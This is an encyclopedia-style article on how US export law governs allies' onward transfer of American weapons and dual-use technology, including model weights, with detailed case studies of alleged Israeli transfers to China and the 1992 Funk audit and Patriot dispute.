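# Onward transfer of American technology from allies to third countries

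## How American technology reaches allies, and the rules on passing it on

The United States supplies weapons, technical designs and computing equipment to friendly countries, usually on terms that limit what the recipient may do with them. Transfers through its government arms-sales system came to $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025). Allies and partners paid for $96.9 billion of that themselves.

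An onward transfer is the passing of technology from the country that received it to another country, with or without permission. If the supplying country did not authorize the transfer, it is a diversion. The destination is called a third country because it is neither the supplier nor the first recipient. American arms regulations use both "retransfer" and "re-export" for onward transfers. For dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and computer chips, the term is "re-export".

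### The routes to an ally

Most of that $117.9 billion moved through Foreign Military Sales, in which the American government is the seller. A foreign government sends a letter of request. The State Department decides whether the sale fits American policy, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), a Pentagon office, runs the case, which can include a review of how much sensitive technology to release. Congress gets advance notice of the larger sales. Both governments then sign a letter of offer and acceptance, a contract that includes the limits on use and resale. In a direct commercial sale, the foreign buyer deals with an American company, which needs an export license from the State Department.

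Allies receive American designs as well as hardware. In *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers* (1995), Duncan Clarke, a professor of international relations, described the Israeli case in detail, drawing largely on interviews with American officials, most of them unnamed. Through 1979, Washington released more than 100 "technical data packages" that let Israel develop, build and maintain American equipment. About a quarter involved state-of-the-art technology. A 1970 data exchange agreement had grown to 28 annexes by 1987, covering subjects from tank systems to software. Joint development involves even closer sharing. The United States paid for Israel's Arrow anti-missile program, which Clarke judged feasible only because of American technology. After years of shared engineering, it can be hard to tell who contributed which part of a design.

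The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods separately. Some shipments need an individual license and some need none. Others go out under a license exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for an individual license. Allies have also obtained American technology by espionage, in which case they signed no contract promising not to pass it on.

### Arms: a promise not to pass them on

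Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, in the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, allows the government to sell arms only to a buyer that has accepted certain duties. The buyer must get the president's consent before giving the item to anyone other than its own officers, employees and agents. It must use the item only for the agreed purposes and protect it about as well as the United States would. The same duties cover training and services, which include technical data. *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*, in the Pentagon's DSCA manual, defines "agent" as only a freight forwarder, so an air force needs consent before giving a missile to a private repair shop in its own country.

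The president may consent to the transfer of a weapon only if the United States would itself supply that weapon to the new recipient. So if the United States refuses to sell a missile to China, it cannot lawfully let an ally pass one on to China. For the more significant items, either the ally must also disable the equipment before it leaves, or the new recipient must promise in writing not to pass it on again without American consent.

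An ally that wants permission fills in a State Department questionnaire on the item, its original cost, the reason for the transfer and the proposed recipient. It must also attach assurances from the recipient's government, unless that government has already given blanket assurances. An official who can bind the whole government, usually someone in the foreign ministry, must sign them. The State Department decides case by case. Large transfers also go to Congress, which can block them by joint resolution. The usual thresholds are an original cost of $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other articles and services. They rise to $25 million and $100 million if the recipient is a NATO member, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea or New Zealand.

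The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons that companies sold under license. Here too, the holder needs written approval before any resale. The commercial invoice must carry a warning that the buyer may not pass the goods on "either in their original form or after being incorporated into other items". For significant military equipment, the foreign buyer and the end user must also sign a non-transfer certificate before the State Department will issue the license.

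One exception covers parts. An ally may sell a weapon of its own that contains American components to the governments just listed without American consent, provided that the components are not significant military equipment or controlled missile technology, the sale stays under certain values, and the seller notifies Washington within 30 days. For any other sale of a foreign weapon, a single controlled American component can be enough to require American consent.

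### What happens after a breach

The Act requires the president to report promptly to Congress any information that a substantial violation of the rules on use, transfer or security may have occurred. He must also report immediately any transfer made without consent, whether or not the violation is substantial. Successive presidents have delegated this reporting to the State Department. If the president or Congress finds that a country has committed a substantial violation, the country loses its eligibility for American arms credits and sales until the violation has stopped and it has given assurances against a repeat. The president can continue cash sales and deliveries by certifying that a cutoff would harm American security, unless Congress overrules him.

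Washington relies on end-use monitoring to learn of violations. This means checking that exported items are where they should be and that the recipient uses them as agreed. American embassy officers make at least one routine check each quarter, often while on other business. They also inventory the most sensitive items by serial number every year.

*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found 158 incidents in the Pentagon's tracking system as of February 2025. Many were not diversions, since the list includes lost equipment and poor storage. The State Department had told Congress of three violations since 2019, and for most of the other incidents it could not show that it had considered whether to report them. GAO also examined 12 selected incidents and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales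 to the partners involved while the investigations were open. The State Department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed every one as open in June 2026.

Reports to Congress were scarce in earlier decades too. Clarke counted 17 from 1975 through 1993. The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence that an ally did not pass on what it received.

The State Department checks licensed commercial sales through a separate program called Blue Lantern. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 ended unfavorably, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual figures by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An unfavorable finding does not prove diversion, but a rate close to a third would still be concerning.

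### Dual-use goods: rules that follow the item

The Export Administration Regulations depend less on a promise between governments and more on the item itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, claims jurisdiction over every US-origin item "wherever located", according to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A US-origin chip that a dealer in Malaysia ships to China is still under American law. If a firm in one foreign country shows controlled technical know-how to an employee from another, the regulations generally treat that as a re-export to the employee's country. Whether a transfer under US jurisdiction needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

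Foreign products with American parts are subject to a minimum-content rule called the *de minimis* rule. To apply it, a manufacturer divides the value of the controlled American content by the value of the finished product. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a license to be sent to the same destination on its own. The threshold is usually 25 percent, but 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran.

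Suppose a firm in an allied country sells a measuring instrument for $100,000, of which $20,000, or 20 percent, is controlled American parts. The American rules would not cover a sale to China, but they would cover a sale to Iran. If the American parts were worth $30,000, or 30 percent, the rules would cover the sale to China as well.

For some goods the threshold is zero. For example, a foreign product that contains any amount of certain American military components falls under the rules if it is going to a country on the American arms-embargo list, which includes China.

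The calculation has a gap because, as BIS states, it does not count technology that a manufacturer used to design or make a product. A firm could learn everything from American blueprints, build with local parts and still have an American content share of zero.

The foreign-direct-product rules close part of that gap. An item made abroad can fall under American jurisdiction because it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or because it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. If the allied firm makes an advanced AI chip with no American parts, but on machines that are the direct product of listed American technology, the chip is still under American rules wherever it goes. Each rule has its own list of products and, in most cases, its own list of destinations or users, so the rules don't cover products outside those lists. The April 2026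 text also contains such a rule for AI models.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

Accusations that an ally "leaked American technology" can refer to quite different events. All the examples in the table except the Phalcon come from Clarke.

| What is at issue | Example | Position under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Resale of an American item | Cluster bombs that Israel passed to Ethiopia | A breach unless Washington consented |
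| Sale of an ally's product with American parts | Boeing 707s that Israel Aircraft Industries fitted with refueling systems and sold in South America | For arms, a breach without consent unless the exception for parts applies; for dual-use goods, it depends on content and destination |
| Sale of a copied design | Israel's Mapatz anti-tank missile, a close copy of the American TOW-2 | Disputed |
| Sale of an ally's own technology, to which Washington objects | The Phalcon radar, which Israel agreed to sell to China | No breach; Washington has to rely on pressure |
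| Loss through firms, staff or spies | American thermal tank sights that the Dutch company Delft reportedly sold to China | Often a breach by the firm or person, not by a government decision |

The law is most contested on reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn its design and make a copy or variant. Israeli officials have argued that their engineers transform American technology so thoroughly, and often improve it so much, that the result is Israeli. Most American officials hold that a product derived from US-origin technology stays under American control however much the engineers changed it, and Clarke agrees.

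The American case looks strongest where Israel worked from technical data that Washington had released under an agreement, because the promise not to retransfer covers that data. It is weaker where engineers learned by dismantling a missile and used no American parts or documents in the copy. Even then, dismantling the missile may break the promise to use it only for agreed purposes. GAO notes that the Pentagon, in its manual, tells American officers abroad to report any sign of reverse engineering.

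None of this applies to an ally's own technology. Neither the United States nor Israel held that the Phalcon contained American technology, so counting the case as a diversion would overstate the number of diversions. When technology is lost through a company or a spy, it matters who made the decision. A government whose contractor sells secrets has not chosen to transfer them, but it may still have failed in its duty to keep the technology secure.

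### Why model weights raise the same question

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which leaves little for an ally to leak, and BIS regulations generally do not cover published software. Onward transfer is therefore mainly a concern for closed-weight models, which developers let people use without publishing the weights. Customers abroad normally have remote access, meaning they use the model over a network without possessing it.

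That changes when a developer puts a copy of the weights in a data center in an allied country, perhaps to serve local customers or that country's government. The host country then has on its territory something that it did not make and that rivals of the United States want. The host government or a local firm could pass the files on, or a spy could steal them.

Onward transfer is a harder problem with model weights than with missiles. A copy of the weights is exact, so the recipient doesn't need to reverse engineer anything. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted the files, as embassy officers count missiles by serial number, would find none missing.

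## American designs copied and resold: Israeli sales to China in the 1980s and 1990s

An ally can gradually turn an American weapon into a product to sell as its own. Its engineers reverse engineer the weapon, often using technical data that Washington released, and alter the design. Local factories then make substitutes for the American parts. As long as the product contains an American part, Washington can object to any sale on that ground. Once all the American parts have been replaced, American officials have to show where the design came from.

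Israel's Kfir fighter used an American engine, so Israel needed Washington's approval to export it. GAO reported in June 1983 that Israel had received this approval for a sale to Ecuador. Clarke argued in *Foreign Policy* in summer 1995 that Israel's arms makers tried to reduce this dependence on the United States by replacing American components with close local copies. They also sold the know-how to make their weapons, according to *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron 2013), a study of Israel's technology transfers to China. A buyer could then copy the design in turn and build its own version.

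The usual figure for the foreign content of Israeli exports comes from the same 1983 report, for which Israeli officials told GAO that most of their technological exports in 1981 and 1982 had an import component of about 36 percent. Clarke quotes the figure to show how much Israel depended on the United States, but it covers imports from all countries. GAO also found that almost every Israeli arms program had some American input, and that Israel's electronics industry acquired about 35 percent of its technical expertise from the United States. The public version of the report omits the table of American inputs, so readers cannot tell how large they were in any particular weapon.

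### Why Israel sold to China

Israel built up its arms industry after France stopped supplying it on the eve of the 1967 war. Its own forces bought too few weapons to keep the factories busy. According to Evron, American aid added to the problem because Israel had to spend much of its military budget with American suppliers. Israeli firms therefore looked for buyers abroad. Israel Aircraft Industries, the largest of them, drew 80 percent of its revenue from exports, according to Clarke. Defense Minister Moshe Arens said in 1992 that Israel "has no choice but to export some defense items", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Pressing Israel on Arms-Transfer Reports*.

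In early 1978, Shoul Eisenberg, an Israeli businessman with contacts in the Chinese leadership, told Defense Minister Ezer Weizman that he could open the Chinese market. Israel then prohibited all arms exports to China. Weizman, Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan agreed to allow the sales and keep them secret. According to Evron, they did so because Israel risked losing a major customer with the collapse of the Shah's regime in Iran, and because they judged that the United States would not object. Eisenberg received exclusive rights as middleman and a commission of more than 15 percent. He also lent his private Boeing 707 to carry officials and engineers to China unnoticed.

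The same unit of Israel's Defense Ministry both licensed and promoted these exports, and the foreign ministry had little say. Licensing officials worried mainly about sensitive technology leaking to Israel's enemies, and much less about diplomatic trouble with third parties.

Estimates of the trade vary widely. Evron counts more than 60 deals by 2000, conservatively estimated at $1 billion to $2 billion. The CIA told a Senate committee in 1993 that China's costs might come to several billion dollars, according to the JTA, a Jewish news agency. Morton Miller, a former State Department analyst, put the figure at $8 billion to $10 billion in The Independent's *Israel accused of selling US secrets to China*. These totals include Israel's own products, so they do not measure how much American technology reached China.

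The CIA named programs for jet fighters, air-to-air missiles and tanks in its assessment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israel Confirms It Has Been Selling Arms to China, as CIA Reported*. The best-documented allegations about American technology concern the same kinds of weapons.

### The Python-3 and China's PL-8

The Sidewinder is an American heat-seeking missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. Clarke traces Israel's Python-3 to one version of it, the AIM-9L, and says the Python's predecessor, the Shafrir-2, drew heavily on earlier Sidewinders. Military Periscope's *Python 3 AAM* notes that both Israeli missiles look like the Sidewinder and share its "rollerons", small wheels on the fins that spin in the airflow and keep the missile from rolling.

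China received finished Python missiles from Israel, then assembled them from Israeli parts, and later made them entirely from Chinese parts under the name PL-8. Clarke writes that China apparently sold some PL-8s to Iraq. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same sale in March 1992, citing American officials. Clarke cites that article, so the two accounts may not be independent.

Israel had a serious answer, which Emerson (1992) set out in detail in *Off Target*, a critical review of the American press coverage. Israeli officials pointed to differences between the Python and the AIM-9L in dimensions, weight and warhead. They also said that Israel and the United States had worked together on air-to-air missiles for years before each developed its own. Ze'ev Schiff, defense correspondent of the Israeli newspaper *Ha'aretz*, added that Israel first sold Pythons to China before it had received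 any AIM-9Ls.

If Schiff's dates are right, Israel could not have based the first Pythons it sold on dismantled AIM-9Ls, but it could still have learned from older Sidewinders through the Shafrir. There is therefore good evidence that the Python descends from an American design, and that China received the Python and learned to make it. The evidence is much weaker on whether the missiles China received contained American parts or relied on American technical data.

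From 1992 the State Department withheld licenses for the American components that Israel wanted for its Python missiles. This put pressure on Israel's own production, but China already had the missile.

### The Mapatz anti-tank missile

According to Clarke, Israel sold the Mapatz (also spelled Mapats), its alleged copy of the TOW-2, to South Africa, Venezuela and China without authorization. The case is weaker than the one about the Python because, as Emerson pointed out, the launcher steers the TOW through a trailing wire, whereas the Mapatz uses a laser. Israeli engineers could still have copied the body, warhead or launcher. Israeli defense officials said the United States asked in writing to acquire Mapatz technology.

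It is also uncertain whether China received the missile at all. Emerson, summarizing the *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes the sale to South Africa as alleged and the one to China only as possible.

### Tank sights on the battlefield

Clarke alleges that Israel and the Dutch company Delft both sold American thermal sights to China without permission. Thermal sights let a tank crew see targets by their heat. China mounted sights on its Type 69 tanks and sold some of the tanks to Iraq, which used them against American Marines in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States afterward obtained physical evidence of the transfer.

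The claim does not depend on how much an engineer changed a design. If the sights were American, both sellers needed consent. A captured sight is also better evidence of what China received than an intelligence report about a secret contract. But Clarke relies on unnamed former officials. He says Israel provided the sights used against the Marines, but does not explain how anyone ruled out Delft as the source. The sights were discovered only after China had passed them to a country at war with the United States.

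Even when a weapon is in hand, its route can be disputed. Clarke writes that American intelligence agencies obtained a cluster bomb that Israel had passed to Ethiopia. Defense Department officials told Emerson that Ethiopia's cluster bombs came from Cardoen, a Chilean company. Both could be partly right, since Clarke also lists Israeli cluster-bomb exports to Chile, but neither account shows that bombs went from Israel to Ethiopia through Chile.

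### The Lavi and the J-10

The Lavi, an Israeli fighter jet, began in 1979 as a cheap ground-attack aircraft and became a much more advanced one. Israel financed 90 percent of its development and initial production with American military loans that Congress later forgave, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1987).

Much of the technology in the Lavi fighter was American. The engine came from Pratt & Whitney. In April 1983 the Reagan administration approved licenses for American firms to do early design work on the composite wing and tail. It also released production technology for the flight-control computer and for the devices that move the control surfaces. GAO noted that Israel would need American approval to sell the Lavi abroad because of the engine and the American technology in its airframe and electronics. The Pentagon opposed the project, partly because it feared Israel would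 re-export the technology. Israel cancelled the Lavi in 1987.

Late in 1994, American officials said that Israel and China had built a prototype of a Chinese fighter based on the Lavi and containing extensive American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Says Israel Gave Combat Jet Plans to China*. The fighter was then called the F-10 and is now the J-10. The article also cited a trade-press report that Israel Aircraft Industries had guided the work under a 1992 contract. Globes' *Congressional Report on Chinese Spying Indicates Israeli Involvement* says American publications had suggested that Israel was trying to recover its losses on the Lavi.

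Marvin Klemow, an executive at Israel Aircraft Industries' Washington subsidiary, denied any illegal transfer. He said the company applied for a license whenever American technology required one and had not applied for any to send Lavi technology to China. The lack of applications is consistent with sending China no American technology, but also with sending some without a license. Klemow would not say whether the company was supplying non-American technology from the Lavi.

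Clarke reports that David Ivri, the director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, acknowledged in an Associated Press interview that Israel had sold China "some technology on aircraft" and that some Israeli companies might not have "clean hands". Ivri also suggested that any spinoffs from the Lavi were Israel's own work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington Investigates Reports Israel Helped China Develop Jet* (1995). The remaining dispute was therefore mostly about whether the technology Israel had sold was Israeli or American.

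The Office of Naval Intelligence said that China had acquired American technology through Israel "in the form of the Lavi fighter", Ramon Lopez reported in the trade magazine *Flight International*. American defense intelligence officials still held this view in 2008, when they told The Washington Times that engineers from the Lavi program had helped the Chinese and that the Lavi and the Chinese plane shared many design elements.

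Russian engineers also worked on the J-10. According to Vayu Aerospace's *Metamorphoses of the Lavi into PLAAF J-10*, staff of a Siberian aeronautical institute described the plane as a "melting pot" of foreign technology, with a design more or less derived from the Lavi. The J-10 is not a straight copy, however. The EurAsian Times notes that the two planes differ in size and wings, and that China says the supposedly borrowed features came from its own cancelled J-9.

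Israel very probably helped with the J-10, and the Lavi probably influenced its design, but public accounts do not identify a particular American drawing or component in the Chinese plane. The Lavi's most obviously American part, its engine, apparently played no role, since experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists expected Russia to supply the engines. They expected Israel to help mainly with radar and other electronics, where it had its own products. The National Interest's *Did Israel 'Transfer' Military Technology to Help China Build the J-10 Fighter?* says that a radar derived from an Israeli model went into the J-10.

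After reports that Iran wanted at least 24 J-10s, Israeli officials had second thoughts about such deals, according to Aviation Week's *Israel May Face Technology from Its Own Programs*.

### Israel's replies and the law

Israel's more concrete defense was that its exports contained no American parts. It said it built one version of the Python missile with American components for its own air force and an export version with Israeli or European substitutes. It made the same claim about the Popeye, an air-to-ground missile.

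American officials did not believe Israel's claim about the export Popeye. They told Clarke that they knew of no separate factory, assembly line or inventory system for an export version, and that Israel's purchasing office in New York kept requesting American parts. The requests are weak evidence, because Israel would have needed those parts for its own air force. Emerson reports that Israel refused to name its other suppliers, saying that Washington had previously tried to stop it from buying elsewhere. The reason is understandable, but the refusal left American officials unable to check the claim.

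Removing the American parts would not settle the legal question. The 1970 data exchange agreement covered air-to-air weapons, among other things. If a European factory made a replacement part from an American drawing, Israel's promise would still cover the drawing. To prove a breach, Washington would need to show which documents the engineers had used, and the published evidence on the Python does not identify them.

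Israel's other defense was that its engineers had transformed the technology into something Israeli. This argument has considerable merit. The United States and Israel had spent 25 years on joint research and weapons development, and officials on both sides told Emerson that they could no longer tell which country some of the work belonged to. For its part, the United States sold Arab countries equipment that incorporated Israeli technology, such as improved fuel tanks for the F-15.

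American accounts of the Popeye missile's origin conflict. Clarke cites a leaked Pentagon memorandum in which the American company Martin Marietta maintained that the Popeye was "99 percent" American technology and virtually identical to its own HAVE NAP missile. He also repeats a Pentagon official's charge that Israel had copied HAVE NAP. But American officials, including some in the Air Force, told Emerson that Israel had developed the missile and the Air Force had then bought it. If they were right, the transfer went from Israel to the United States, the reverse of what the Pentagon official charged.

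The transformation argument is weaker legally. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act sets no point at which changes release the recipient from its promise, but it also does not explicitly extend that promise to a new product made without American parts or data. In 1992 the State Department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, acknowledged "a big difference of opinion" over how to read the Act, as quoted in The Washington Times' *Israel* (1992), an editorial that defended Israel.

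Israel's defense is therefore fairly strong for the Mapatz, which had different guidance and no publicly known link to American data. It is weak for the Lavi, because Washington had licensed technologies for that plane and expected to control its export. If any of those technologies reached China without consent, later Israeli improvements would not excuse the transfer.

Clarke charges more broadly that Israel passed on American technology more often than other allies did, that the technology was more sensitive, and that the Israeli government usually approved the transfers. Seven of the 17 reports of violations he counted concerned Israel. Emerson notes that Britain, Germany and Japan, among other allies, had similar disputes with Washington. The Israeli cases became far better known after a 1992 State Department audit and an allegation that China had obtained Patriot missile technology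 from Israel.

Like Clarke, Emerson relies heavily on unnamed officials. The 1978 decision and the licensing system support Clarke's claim that the sales to China were government policy, but they do not show how much of what Israel sold was American.

### Did Washington quietly approve?

Some Israelis and journalists have suggested that the Reagan administration tacitly let Israel pass American equipment to South Africa. Clarke reports that Assistant Secretary of Defense Henry Rowen investigated the claim in 1990 and found it false. Former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his former assistant secretary Richard Armitage denied any tacit approval for South Africa or any other country. These men had a reason to deny it, since approval would have implicated their department, but Clarke found little credible evidence against them. In the Iran-contra affair, by contrast, American officials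 explicitly approved Israeli transfers to Iran.

In 1994 a congressional staff member suggested to the Los Angeles Times that Washington might similarly have used Israel to supply China with what it could not supply directly. The idea is somewhat plausible because during the 1980s the United States saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold it military technology. In 1986 it agreed to a $550 million project, Peace Pearl, to give Chinese fighters modern radar and electronics. Washington suspended the project after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and China pulled out in 1990 and then turned to Israel.

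Other officials insisted that the United States neither wanted nor accepted the transfer of Lavi technology. Yet White House and State Department officials said they had made no formal protest to Israel about the Chinese fighter. Some in the administration reportedly saw little reason to worry, because the technology dated from the 1980s and the plane was years from entering service.

Israeli officials said in 1993 that Washington knew what they were doing, according to the JTA. Even if it did, knowing did not amount to consenting, and the president could consent only to the transfer of items the United States would itself have supplied to China. Some items might have met that condition before 1989, but doing so would have been much harder after Washington halted its own military sales.

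American tolerance helps explain why Israel kept selling arms to China. According to Evron, two decades without outside interference led Israel's defense establishment to assume that the trade could continue. The trade shrank during the 1990s, but he attributes the decline to Russia, which had begun selling China advanced weapons at low prices.

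## Why onward transfers are hard to prove: the 1992 audit and the Patriot dispute

Most of the charges that Israel passed American technology to China came from intelligence reports that the public could not read. In spring 1992, two disputes made some of these charges public. Sherman Funk, the State Department's inspector general, accused officials there of ignoring years of such reports. Newspapers also published a leaked allegation that Israel had given China the secrets of the Patriot, the American system that defended Israel against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Officials never agreed on how much of what was alleged was true.

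### How Washington finds out

An ally's written promise gives American officials a legal basis for complaint if the ally breaks it. To find out whether it has, they rely on inspections, intelligence and, occasionally, captured weapons.

Inspectors can notice that an item is missing or that someone has opened it. One American officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers when he counted the missiles, and that he would examine a missile for tampering if its seal was broken. But these checks require access, and several embassy teams said that fighting or the host government's restrictions had kept them away from weapons stores.

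Intelligence agencies can instead find out what the third country has acquired. They can rarely publish the evidence without exposing their sources, which makes it hard for the accused ally to reply. Emerson pointed out that in 1992 Israeli officials had to answer an intelligence report they could not see.

A captured weapon is harder to dispute, but such finds are rare, and officials do not always investigate them. In April 2022 the State Department heard that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's tracking system contained the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed in 2024. The responsible State Department official told GAO he had not investigated the case.

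### The Funk audit

According to Duncan Clarke, Funk's audit began in 1990 because American arms companies were complaining that the State Department took too long over export licenses. It was not originally meant to investigate Israel. Funk's staff then learned that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate government body that reviewed some applications, had a thick file of objections to exports to Israel, all of which the State Department's licensing office had ignored. An analyst at the agency suggested that the auditors look into 12 allegations from intelligence reports. They also read a 1990 study by the intelligence agencies titled *Israel: Marketing U.S. Strategic Technology*, and CIA officials briefed Funk.

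Funk completed his report in March 1992 and released a 69-page public version on April 1. He wrote that reliable intelligence showed "a systematic and growing pattern of unauthorized transfers" going back to about 1983. In the public version, he called the country responsible only a "major recipient" of American military technology, because naming it would have made the report secret. He named Israel and some other countries in the classified version.

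Funk mainly criticized the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, which ran the licensing office. He found that the bureau had ignored scores of intelligence reports of apparent violations and had not passed them on to senior officials or Congress. He recommended disciplining its head, Assistant Secretary of State Richard Clarke (not the professor Duncan Clarke).

The licensing office had barely looked for violations itself. It had made only three or four end-use checks in Israel, none of them on a major weapons system, despite thousands of commercial sales there. Even at 2,000 sales, that is at most one check for every 500.

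Some of the classified material later became public. The Institute for Research: Middle Eastern Policy, an advocacy group, requested it in 2009 and received a redacted annex in 2011, after two appeals. The State Department refused to restore the country's redacted name. According to the group's summary, *Report of Audit*, one check found American telemetry equipment, which sends measurements over a distance, being used in a prohibited way. The licensing office closed the case without taking action.

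Funk concluded that Israel's many agreements to obey American law "are not an effective mechanism" for securing compliance. In the annex, his auditors recalled telling embassy staff that relying entirely on such assurances was inadequate, especially from a country that, "according to numerous intelligence reports, is systematically violating U.S. arms control laws". In its headline, IRmep omits the reference to intelligence reports and presents the claim as the auditors' own finding, although they were citing the intelligence and had not confirmed it themselves.

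Funk also wanted the State Department to estimate the value of the transfers and recover money where it legally could, JTA reported. He recommended that the department approve future licenses for Israel only if Americans could make "comprehensive end-use checks".

### Objections to the audit

Richard Clarke's bureau replied in writing that Funk had treated any story in an intelligence publication as true. It said its job was to analyze and investigate such reports, not to react "in a knee-jerk fashion". The bureau had a fair point about evidence, but its defense was weak because it had made so few checks.

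Others doubted the intelligence itself. An interagency review of much of the same material found "almost all" of the reports of Israeli violations "not credible", according to *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an April 1992 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor that defended Richard Clarke. A senior Defense Department official who had read the underlying reports told Emerson that Funk had misrepresented them. But Duncan Clarke cites a 1990 letter in which CIA director William Webster confirmed that the intelligence on unauthorized Israeli re-exports was highly credible. The review and the letter are hard to reconcile unless they covered different reports.

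The State Department's legal adviser opposed disciplining Richard Clarke for failing to take action "required neither by law, regulation, nor department policy". That claim is doubtful for reports to Congress, which the law requires for any substantial violation that "may have occurred". Credible intelligence could therefore trigger the duty to report before anyone has proved a violation.

Some critics accepted that Israel had made unauthorized sales but thought them trivial. After a classified briefing for House members, a congressional source told JTA that the American items seemed to be things like "screws, nuts and bolts". Menachem Maron, a former director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, said that Israel had used American components of the kind sold in hardware stores. He said that Israel had replaced them with its own when Washington refused an export license.

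This description hardly fits the allegations about missiles such as the Python-3. The congressional source and Funk's supporters may have been talking about different things, because counting the American parts in a product would not reveal a copied design.

The Washington Times quoted Margaret Tutwiler, the State Department's spokeswoman, as calling the audit "inconclusive" and saying that Funk's office had not written it to draw conclusions. She was largely right as far as Israel was concerned. Funk was auditing an American office, and to show that it had neglected its duty, he had to establish that serious reports had come in and that nobody had acted on them, but he did not have to prove each transfer. His audit is therefore good evidence that the State Department was not looking for violations, but much weaker evidence for any particular Israeli sale.

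Duncan Clarke mentions two later reviews that supported Funk: a secret study by an Israeli government unit and a 1993 review by a staff member of the House intelligence committee. Clarke learned of their findings from unnamed American officials, so they add only a little to the case.

Richard Clarke received a mild reprimand and moved to the National Security Council staff. His defenders pointed out that he had held up licenses for Israel and raised the problem privately with senior Israelis. Funk was not persuaded, and told The New York Times in 1999 that Clarke had been "unilaterally adopting a policy that was counter to the law", according to The Forward's *Bushies Skip Opportunity To Rip Foe Over Israel*.

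Licensing remained careless after the audit. In January 1992 American officials learned that an Israeli firm was improperly selling parts for F-16 fighters. The State Department still gave the firm an export license in May 1993, because nobody had added it to the watchlist of suspicious companies. Congress's auditors found 220 licenses from October 1989 through August 1993 that involved parties that should have been on the list but were not, and 165 of those licenses were for exports to Israel.

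### The Patriot allegation

During the Gulf War, the United States gave Israel two Patriot batteries on condition that it not share the technology with other countries, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology entry *Wednesday, March 11, 1992*. On March 12, 1992, the Washington Times reported on its front page that the Bush administration was investigating intelligence that Israel had secretly supplied China with a Patriot missile "or its technology". Officials declined to comment on the record, but some confirmed the allegation to reporters anonymously the same day. The technology would have helped China modify its M-9 and M-11 ballistic missiles to get past American defenses.

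Officials later told Emerson that the intelligence report had raised only the possibility that China had Patriot technology, not a missile. Rowan Scarborough, one of the reporters on the story, insisted that the report had also mentioned a missile. The difference mattered because inspectors could look for a missing missile.

Israel denied the charge and agreed to let a joint team from the State and Defense Departments examine its Patriots. Sinclair Martel, one of Richard Clarke's deputies, led the visit in late March. He was an awkward choice because Funk was about to accuse Clarke's bureau of ignoring Israeli violations. The team found no evidence of an unauthorized transfer.

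On April 2 Tutwiler announced that Israel had "a clean bill of health on the Patriot issue". JTA reported this as the Bush administration's verdict, but Duncan Clarke writes that the Pentagon did not join the State Department in clearing Israel. Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York, called on President Bush to apologize to Israel.

Funk had not examined the Patriot allegation in the audit, which came out a day before the announcement. The announcement therefore did not show that the audit was wrong, although some of Israel's supporters argued that it discredited the audit as well.

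On April 8 the Washington Times published a second leaked claim, that two Chinese diplomats had told Americans that Israel had transferred Patriot technology. The Christian Science Monitor piece suggested that the leaker wanted to counter the State Department's announcement. Even if the diplomats did say this, it is unclear how they would have known or why they would have told the Americans.

In January 1993 Robert Gates, the outgoing CIA director, said that China had Patriot technology but that American officials disagreed about whether it had come from Israel. Officials told Duncan Clarke that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had concluded after an intelligence briefing that Israel was the source. Senior State Department officials would not blame Israel, and Richard Clarke still rejected the allegation in his memoir, *Against All Enemies*.

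China reportedly provided information about its M-9 and M-11 missiles in exchange for the technology. In May 1993 it announced that it would stop exporting these missiles to Syria and Iran, two of Israel's enemies. The announcement is consistent with a bargain with Israel, but it is weak evidence of one because Washington was also pressing China to limit its missile exports.

### Why counting missiles could not settle the question

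Many American officials discounted the inspection because they believed that Israel had given China technical documents about the Patriot. They had a good argument, since documents can be copied without leaving anything missing. The inspectors found no missiles missing, which is strong evidence that China did not receive a complete one, because they would probably have noticed the gap unless Israel had recorded the missile as fired in the war.

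If someone had photocopied a manual or a set of drawings, the missiles and the original papers would all have remained in place, just as copying model weights leaves the originals in place. The inspectors would have found nothing whether or not anyone had made copies, so their result is almost no evidence on the more serious allegation, which concerned technology.

Investigators looking for copied documents would have had to ask who had access to them and which engineers had met Chinese officials, but Israel had agreed only to let the team examine the missiles. Even if Gates was right that China had the technology, that would not prove Israel supplied it, because China might have obtained it from another country with Patriots or by spying on an American contractor. An identifying mark, such as an error found only in Israel's copies, might have linked the technology to Israel, but Duncan Clarke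 reports none.

China probably obtained Patriot technology, since the CIA director said so openly, but there is no public proof that Israel supplied it. The State Department's "clean bill of health" went further than the inspection could justify.

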